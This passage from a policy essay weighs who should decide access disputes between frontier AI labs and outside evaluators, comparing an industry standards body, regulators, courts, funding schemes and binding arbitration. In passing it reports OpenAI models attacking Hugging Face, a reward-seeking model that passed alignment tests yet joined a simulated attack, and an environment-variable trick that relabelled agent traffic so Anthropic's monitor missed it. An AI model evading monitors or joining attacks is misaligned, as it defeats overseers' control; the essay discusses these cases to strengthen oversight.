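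On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Stan (2026) gives its tentative name in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and writes that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports did not describe the body's enforcement powers. 李 adds that the working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself, since the US government's centre already does some of this work but may lack the resources to keep up.

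None of these reports gives the authority a role in access disputes, but it could have one like FINRA's. A customer can take a broker to arbitration at FINRA even if their contract has no arbitration clause, and FINRA can suspend a broker that doesn't pay what the arbitrators award. An AI authority could likewise let any certified evaluator bring a case against any member lab, which would solve the consent problem for every lab that joined.

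FINRA can do this because US law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join, and because a federal agency supervises it. The planned authority would have neither advantage, so a lab that lost a case could leave. Meta and many developers of open models will probably fall outside its first round of evaluations anyway.

The authority's founders would dispute its "weak" rating for independence most. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need to attract world-class staff and pay for large-scale testing. Industry funding isn't always a problem for independence. Companies also fund the PCAOB, but through a fee established by law, so they can't stop paying after a harsh inspection. If contributions to the AI authority were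 voluntary, a lab could withdraw its funding after a harsh evaluation.

Letting the authority certify auditors would make the problem worse. An evaluator that brought a case against Google would be challenging a founder of the authority that controls its certificate. If the authority rules on disputes, someone else should issue the certificates, or at least hear the appeal when an evaluator loses its certificate.

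Evaluators might also have allies inside the authority. Its working group's candidates for scientific adviser included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, although nobody had yet approached some people on the list. Their expertise would be valuable, but a competitor of METR might reasonably worry about whether the authority would treat it fairly.

Labs outside the group have a different complaint. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Small labs could suffer if the authority required access arrangements that only very large companies could afford. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

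Some outsiders would accept the labs' offer on conditions, as in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards need final government approval. It could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. To prevent capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove them. Brundage and colleagues would also have a standard-setting body settle disputes over redactions, with arbitration until that body exists. A body like this would deserve at least a "fair" for independence, but it would probably need legislation, so it couldn't start as soon as the labs' version.

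### Government institutes, regulators and courts

A government institute has the staff to understand a technical dispute and the security arrangements to handle the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest example, but it has ties to both sides. It funds METR and depends on labs for voluntary access to their models, so if it ruled against a lab, it could lose access to the next model. Evaluators have a different reason to doubt the US centre, which has moved towards the White House.

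The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out a weakness in a proposed US framework that would require the centre to evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the lab could go ahead. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether the centre had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

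A rule on access disputes could fail in the same way if the lab's terms applied whenever an overworked decider missed the one-week deadline, because the lab would then benefit from every backlog. A better default is the interim order that does the least lasting harm.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private market of assessors. The small number of labs is also a reason to think that one small public panel could handle all the access disputes.

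A regulator's main advantage is its power, but its independence depends on whose access is in dispute. The European Commission can't be neutral about its own access to a model. It would be much closer to neutral in a dispute between a lab and METR, though politicians might still pressure it. The "fair" rating for speed depends on the law setting a short deadline. Without one, a regulator could easily be as slow as the officials who handle researchers' data requests under the Digital Services Act.

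Two of the three bills before Congress would make this role more important. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations rather than having the government test models directly. These organisations would need access to the labs' models, and the new regulator would be the obvious body to set the terms when they and the labs couldn't agree.

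Courts are independent and can punish a lab that disobeys, but they are slow, and most judges would need a special master to explain the technology. They normally work in public, and although they can keep evidence secret, they have to justify it. Courts are better suited to checking that another decision-maker followed a fair procedure, and then ordering the lab to obey the decision, than to setting the terms themselves.

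### The evaluators' own ties

A lab may also object to the evaluator itself, saying it would open its records to a neutral outsider but not to this one. In September 2026, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives saw existing evaluators as too close to the top AI companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others and takes AI risks very seriously.

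One specific example was that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Another was that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR.

METR answered that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

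These replies are reasonable but incomplete. The timing matters a lot for the finished investigation but much less for the next one. If METR ever took a dispute to a committee of that board, Christiano should have no part in the decision. Refusing the labs' money removes a financial motive, but friendships and the hope of a job remain. Such ties are common because the field is small, but they can still do harm.

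The critics' case also has a gap. An evaluator with strong fears about AI might exaggerate a danger, and one with friends at a lab might play it down, but a list of someone's connections can't show which happened, or whether the person made any mistake at all. The best check is to let other researchers see the evidence, which is another reason to limit redactions.

Replacing today's evaluators wouldn't solve the problem. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, but they have commercial interests of their own. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. These reviewers would have plenty of expertise, but each lab would have to show its secrets to the people most able to profit from them.

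Brundage and colleagues suggest rules that allow for the shortage of experts. A lead auditor should own no direct shares in the lab, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. Someone who has just left a lab could work on a narrow technical question but should not lead the audit. An auditing firm should avoid depending on one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client, but a firm whose only clients were five frontier labs paying equal fees would get 20 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore think the limit for AI may need to be higher.

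The decider needs stricter impartiality rules than the evaluator because both sides need to believe that the decider has no preference. An evaluator can have strong opinions about AI and still run a sound test, much as a scientist can run a sound experiment while expecting a particular result. If a lab objects to an evaluator's staff, the decider can review their disclosed ties and choose a remedy short of exclusion, such as keeping one person away from one set of records.

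### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Several proposals would make evaluators less dependent on labs by giving each lab less control over who evaluates it. An evaluator that doesn't need the lab to invite it back is freer to insist on better terms in an access dispute.

In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, proposed that the government license private verifiers and require each AI company to hire one. The government would set the safety results that verifiers had to achieve, and could revoke the licence of any that performed badly. This combines private expertise with public power, but companies may choose the most lenient verifier.

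Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its evaluations and risk reports. The evaluator could not have any financial ties to the company, and a rating and assignment system would discourage labs from shopping for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If a regulator ran that system, it could attach standard access terms to each assignment, leaving the lab and the evaluator much less to negotiate. But if the regulator chose badly, the lab couldn't go elsewhere.

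Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At the time, they put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. If evaluations at AAL-2, the level that Brundage and colleagues recommend for the leading labs, cost $1 million each, even $10 million would pay for about ten.

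An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would regularly rotate assessors who worked with only one company, and give them a protected channel to report interference. The fund could also pay the decider, so neither side's money was at stake in a ruling. However, it couldn't make a lab open its records, and unless a law required the payments, a lab could stop contributing.

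Many campaigners want the law to decide. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute argued that auditing must be mandatory and independent, and that the government should set binding safety standards. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, similarly told Curi that the labs' voluntary reporting of incidents depended only on their goodwill.

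### Splitting the job by type of term

No candidate does well on all five tests, so dividing the work among several is appealing. A technical expert could rule on access level and testing time, a neutral party with legal training could rule on redactions, and a regulator could enforce both decisions. Each would need to see only some of the lab's secrets. Brundage and colleagues also use different methods for access and redactions.

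The main drawback is that nobody would be responsible for the whole evaluation. Suppose the expert gives an evaluator the raw reasoning text from 30,000 tasks, expecting it to publish a few short extracts. Six weeks later, the lawyer decides that all raw reasoning text is a trade secret. Each ruling might be defensible, but together they would leave the evaluator with a finding it can't show anyone. A lab could also concede a point to the expert because it expected to win later with the lawyer.

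Some terms don't fit neatly into one category. For example, OpenAI's rules don't let Apollo publish an employee's statement without confirming it or getting an attestation. That restriction concerns both access to people and publication. The parties could waste days of a short testing period arguing about who should hear the case.

A lawyer working alone is also poorly suited to decide disputes over redactions, because judging what a rival could use takes technical knowledge. Access disputes raise legal questions too when they depend on what the parties agreed to in a contract.

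A single panel that combines these skills would be better. In collision cases, a judge in England's Admiralty Court can similarly sit with experienced mariners who advise on seamanship. A legally trained chair could decide every term of an evaluation with advice from two technical assessors, one experienced in testing models and the other in protecting them. The parties should see the assessors' advice in the draft decision, so that their own experts can correct it.

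A government body could appoint the panel's members for fixed terms after hearing objections from labs and evaluators, and a levy on the labs could fund it. A regulator would enforce the rulings, and courts would hear complaints about unfair procedure. Until a law creates such a panel, labs and evaluators could name a similar one in their contracts, but a lab that disliked the panel's rulings could leave it out of the next contract.

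## Would binding determination improve oversight?

A public panel for access disputes would need a law, money and several of the few people who understand frontier models. It's worth that cost only if labs end up acting more safely because of it. The argument that they would has four steps:

1. Evaluators accept weak terms because they depend on the labs.
2. A neutral decider would give them better terms.
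3. Better terms would produce better evidence about the risks.
4. Better evidence would change what labs do.

The steps build on each other, so a failure at any one of them would leave labs behaving much as before.

### Why evaluators accept weak terms

Evaluators depend on labs for access. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that organisations without a relationship with the labs often can't get full access, so an evaluator that falls out with a lab can lose the access it needs to do its work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) warns that, without safeguards, evaluators who depend on a lab for future work or become close to its staff may have an incentive to soften their findings.

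*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares paid evaluators to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to rate generously, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk.

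*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic's deal with Accenture is one reason for doubt. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Even if a tribunal gave Accenture every log it asked for, Accenture would still want next year's contract. Accenture might also never ask for a ruling, since a consultancy has little to gain from taking its own client to a tribunal.

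Dependence doesn't explain every weak term. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues write that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. A tribunal could have ordered OpenAI to grant both kinds of access. But the investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and a tribunal couldn't have given them more staff.

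OpenAI also agreed to extra visits during that investigation, which increased the time on site from two days to six. This is weak evidence about routine evaluations, because a lab that has just had a very public failure has good reasons to be generous with access.

### What a neutral decider could change

There is no public example of a binding ruling on an evaluator's access to a frontier model, so the evidence has to come from proposals and from other fields.

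Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure that starts before any dispute. The evaluator writes a plan that sets out its question, the version of the system, its methods and the evidence it needs. An oversight body checks whether the requests are proportionate. If the company objects to a request, it has to suggest an alternative. If the company and the evaluator still disagree, an arbitration authority decides whether the alternative is good enough, and its decision is final and legally binding. Disputes about the findings go to a separate panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work.

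Because the oversight body reviews every plan, an evaluator could get weak terms corrected without accusing its client of anything. That would help a firm in Accenture's position much more than a tribunal that acts only on complaints.

Binding determination would probably improve terms most where the lab now decides alone, as OpenAI does when Transluce asks for more access. But neutral deciders don't always produce balanced results, as arbitration under the No Surprises Act shows. A tribunal also isn't always needed, since evaluators negotiated the right to disclose the limits of their work at OpenAI.

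A bigger problem is that a ruling covers only what the evaluator knows to ask for. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring missed it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside evaluator could not have known to ask about it beforehand.

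Charnock and colleagues propose that the lab grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the evaluator. A decision-maker who adopted that rule would help evaluators more than one who ruled on a fixed list.

### Why access isn't the same as evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results of outside evaluations are useful now that labs have promised access. A case at Anthropic shows why this is difficult. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called "Hacker-Opus", but the same checkpoint was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had complete access to the model and its tests still missed the problem, so an outsider who ran the same tests with the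 same access would probably have missed it too.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests treating evaluations as experiments and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In its example, a paper claims that a treatment suppresses production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. But the researchers measured only the amount of protein, and the cells might be breaking it down faster. Similarly, a monitor that catches 95 percent of staged attacks may have faced only weak ones. An evaluator who can read the lab's test records can check how strong the attacks were, so access helps most when the evaluator knows what to look for.

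Cotra points out that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, which is a problem for any decider who wants to start from a lab's safety claim. If a lab says only that its safeguards are "robust", nobody can work out how many transcripts a test needs, so the decider would first have to make the lab say something more precise. Cotra adds that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, and deeper access to the benchmark results wouldn't settle that.

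The case for access is still strong. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. METR's discovery at Anthropic is one result at one lab, but someone sending queries from outside probably couldn't have made it.

Evaluators also need better methods, which a tribunal can't provide. Kalkar and colleagues want research institutions to study AI evaluations the way "scientific foundation reviews" study forensic methods, by examining how much empirical support a method has and where it stops working. A tribunal could ask an evaluator to show that its method works before ordering a lab to open sensitive records, which would spare labs some pointless intrusion. But it couldn't demand much evidence, because nearly every method in this field is new.

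### What labs do with the findings

*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if they are rigorous and feed into decisions. The best evidence on whether labs act on outside findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, then looked for public signs that companies or policymakers had responded.

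| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might be a credible safety hazard under the labs' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |
| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 of 211 |
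| Cases of binding action by policymakers | 1 |

The 86 percent is closer to an upper limit on how often labs ignored serious findings than to an estimate of it, so it is less damaging than it looks to the idea that evidence changes what labs do. To count as responding, a company had to publicly document a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and say that it was responding to the finding. A lab that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counted as not responding. Labs have some decent reasons to stay quiet, since describing a flaw can help attackers.

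The counts also combine findings from deep access with findings from ordinary queries, so they can't show whether labs pay more attention to better evidence.

The usefulness of an access tribunal depends heavily on the share of flaws that labs fix quietly. Suppose the labs' systems contain 100 serious flaws and evaluators now find 30 of them. The table compares a reform that doubles the number of flaws evaluators find with one that gets labs to fix 90 percent of the flaws they hear about. The numbers are invented, except for the 14 percent, which is the share of public responses in the Belfer Center study.

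| Reform | Flaws fixed if labs now fix 14% of those found | Flaws fixed if labs now fix 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 21 |
| Evaluators find 60 flaws | 8 | 42 |
| Labs fix 90% of what evaluators find | 27 | 27 |
| Both | 54 | 54 |

Making labs respond to findings would improve oversight far more than giving evaluators better access if labs ignore most findings, but less if they quietly fix most of them. Nobody outside the labs knows which is closer to the truth, and that is a good reason to make labs report what they fixed.

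Labs do change course after something goes wrong in public. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it "temporarily slowed model development" after the Hugging Face attack. The hope is that an evaluator's report can have the same effect before the damage occurs, but a lab can more easily delay acting on a report than responding to a crisis.

The law may not add much pressure either. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic floated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Many serious findings, such as a monitor that misses a whole category of agent traffic, would fall short of that threshold.

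### Objections to binding decisions

A lab that dislikes binding rulings may invite easier evaluators, or none at all. Charnock and colleagues warn that even without such rulings, fewer labs might take part in voluntary assessments, or labs might allow less access, because granting access exposes a lab to legal and reputational risks it could avoid by staying out. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's forensic report on a data breach. Binding rulings would add to the risk, and a company may leave rather than accept imposed terms, as Meta did when it withdrew news from Canada.

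Some American states have started to change these incentives. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot scheme in Connecticut in which companies that pass an approved organisation's assessment can get supporting evidence for civil cases. Illinois goes further and will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. A lab covered by that law can't avoid audits, but it hires its own auditor, so it could still look for a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separately governed fund choose and pay the evaluator, which would prevent this.

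Arbitration clauses also bind only those who sign them. A legal duty to deal would solve this for labs, but other companies may hold some of the evidence. In Michigan, the state auditor asked the unemployment agency for data about an algorithm the agency used. The agency relied on an outside developer for the data and couldn't supply it completely or on time. An AI evaluator could have the same trouble with a lab's cloud provider. The law would have to cover such suppliers, or the lab would have to secure their cooperation in its contracts.

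Once a tribunal has ruled that five weeks of testing is enough, other labs may treat that minimum as a maximum and offer exactly five weeks. This would be a pity, because Charnock and colleagues make a good case for continuous assessment of systems that change as quickly as a lab's do. The tribunal can reduce the problem by ruling only on what one claim about one system requires, and by letting each ruling expire after perhaps six months, though some labs would still copy the number. Even then, five weeks would be an improvement for evaluators who now get one.

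Arbitration is usually private, so a lab could lose several cases without the public hearing about it. The next evaluator would also have to argue the same points again. The decider could publish a short summary of the evaluator's request, the lab's offer and the ruling, with any secrets removed. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar split for the evaluation's results. The company and the oversight body would get everything, arbitrators would get the parts relevant to their case, and the public would get a statement of the scope, overall result and limitations.

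The two sides might also stop negotiating and send everything to the decider, as happened very often under the No Surprises Act. To discourage this, the decider could refuse to open a case until each side has made a written offer with reasons, and could charge more to a side that took an unreasonable position. The charge would have to be small, or a nonprofit couldn't risk bringing a case against a much richer lab.

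Trade-secret law limits what a government can force a lab to reveal, but the government can still require a lot. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them. But Monsanto had no such claim for pesticide data it submitted after a law had told companies how the government could use and disclose it. A government therefore faces less legal risk if it sets out the access rules in a statute beforehand than if it promises confidentiality and later discloses the information.

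Technology can also reduce what a lab has to reveal. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that outside access can put trade secrets at risk but that researchers can work through a controlled interface. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a "double-blind" pilot. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot as using cryptographically secure environments. Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the partners published the method but no score for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The technique could settle some arguments about benchmark tests, but it wouldn't help with interviews.

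Free-speech law is a bigger obstacle to making labs publish than to making them give access. American courts usually let the government require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. They are more suspicious of rules that make a company take a position on a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found parts of a California law probably unconstitutional because they made social media companies report on how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. A law that made a lab publish its own verdict on a disputed danger might fail for the same reason. Opening logs to an evaluator doesn't require the lab to express an opinion, and the evaluator can publish the verdict instead.

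Evaluators have free-speech rights too, so a decider who keeps a passage out of an evaluator's report has a stronger legal position if the evaluator agreed to the redaction process in its contract.

The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* rejects evaluation regimes altogether, arguing that they let companies carry on until somebody else proves that a system is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove that it's safe. This is a fair criticism of a tribunal that only improves access. The law could shift some of the burden of proof to labs by banning them from using or releasing a model if nobody can test the safety claims it depends on. That wouldn't satisfy people who think no current test can show that a model is safe, and the essay quotes the AI Security Institute's admission that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety.

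### Three weaker measures

Standard terms are a model contract that both sides start from. Charnock and colleagues expect templates to save labs and evaluators from drafting each agreement from scratch. Deciding who writes them is difficult. Staff of evaluation organisations helped write AEF-1, while OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a lab's recommendations for emerging standards. A neutral party would have to reconcile the two.

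Apollo and Transluce have the right to disclose the limitations of their evaluations at OpenAI. Compulsory disclosure would make this a duty for every evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess. They would accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a lab can't improve its result by withholding information.

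Under the remaining measure, a neutral reviewer recommends terms or fixes, and the lab must either follow each recommendation or explain publicly why not. US transport safety works partly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board can't order changes, but the law requires the transportation secretary to answer its recommendations to the department in writing within 90 days.

To compare them, suppose a lab refuses to let an evaluator inspect the code that labels its agents' traffic, and the code contains a flaw like the one METR found at Anthropic.

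| Measure | What happens | Does the evaluator find the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | The evaluator points to the clause on monitoring code, but the lab can delete it before signing | Only if the lab keeps the clause |
| Compulsory limitation disclosure | The report tells readers that the evaluator couldn't inspect the code | No, but readers know about the gap |
| Recommendations with a public answer | The reviewer recommends access, and the lab agrees or publishes its reasons for refusing | Only if the lab agrees |
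| Binding determination | The lab has to open the code | Probably |

### Voluntary and compulsory evaluation

While evaluation is voluntary, the weaker measures are mostly the better choice. A lab that can withdraw can soon stop obeying a ruling it dislikes, and the prospect of such a ruling may keep it from inviting evaluators at all. Standard terms work well when both sides want an evaluation and are short of time. Public answers do little unless the lab cares about its reputation with customers or regulators.

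Limitation disclosure has an advantage in a voluntary system because the duty can fall on the evaluator. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets a state agency designate qualified verification organisations. The state doesn't require labs to use them, but it could refuse to designate any organisation that signs a contract preventing it from disclosing its limitations. An evaluator could then truthfully tell a lab that it would lose its designation if it signed such a contract, which would put it in a stronger bargaining position than reluctance alone. The lab could still hire an evaluator without the designation, so this works only if customers value the designation.

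Even in a voluntary system, binding determination is useful for disputes over a contract that both sides have already signed. It would suit Apollo and OpenAI's argument about what their agreement covers, because OpenAI has already consented to the evaluation and a quick decision would spare both sides a public quarrel.

The case for binding determination is stronger when the law requires evaluation. If nobody decides what access the auditor gets, the lab can offer very little and still claim that it has complied. Standard terms help only if someone can enforce them. A binding decision is then the most direct way to make sure that the required evaluation can answer its question, particularly before a release, when a public explanation of a refusal comes too late to help much.

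Requiring a lab to respond publicly is still the better way to decide what it should fix. An evaluator may be right that a monitor has a gap but wrong about how best to close it, and the lab's engineers usually know more about that. Charnock and colleagues would have the lab publish a report on which recommendations it will adopt, then update the public on its progress. A lab could fill such a report with bland promises, so Kalkar and colleagues add that the evaluator should retest each fix and keep unresolved problems visible in the record. These steps would also show how many findings labs act on.

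Legislators could try to avoid the need for a tribunal by passing a law that an audit with serious gaps doesn't count. The lab would then have a strong reason to provide access, much as a listed company has to satisfy its financial auditor. But an evaluator could hold up a release by demanding records it doesn't need, and the lab would have no quick way to object. The lab might then want a binding decision more than the evaluator does.
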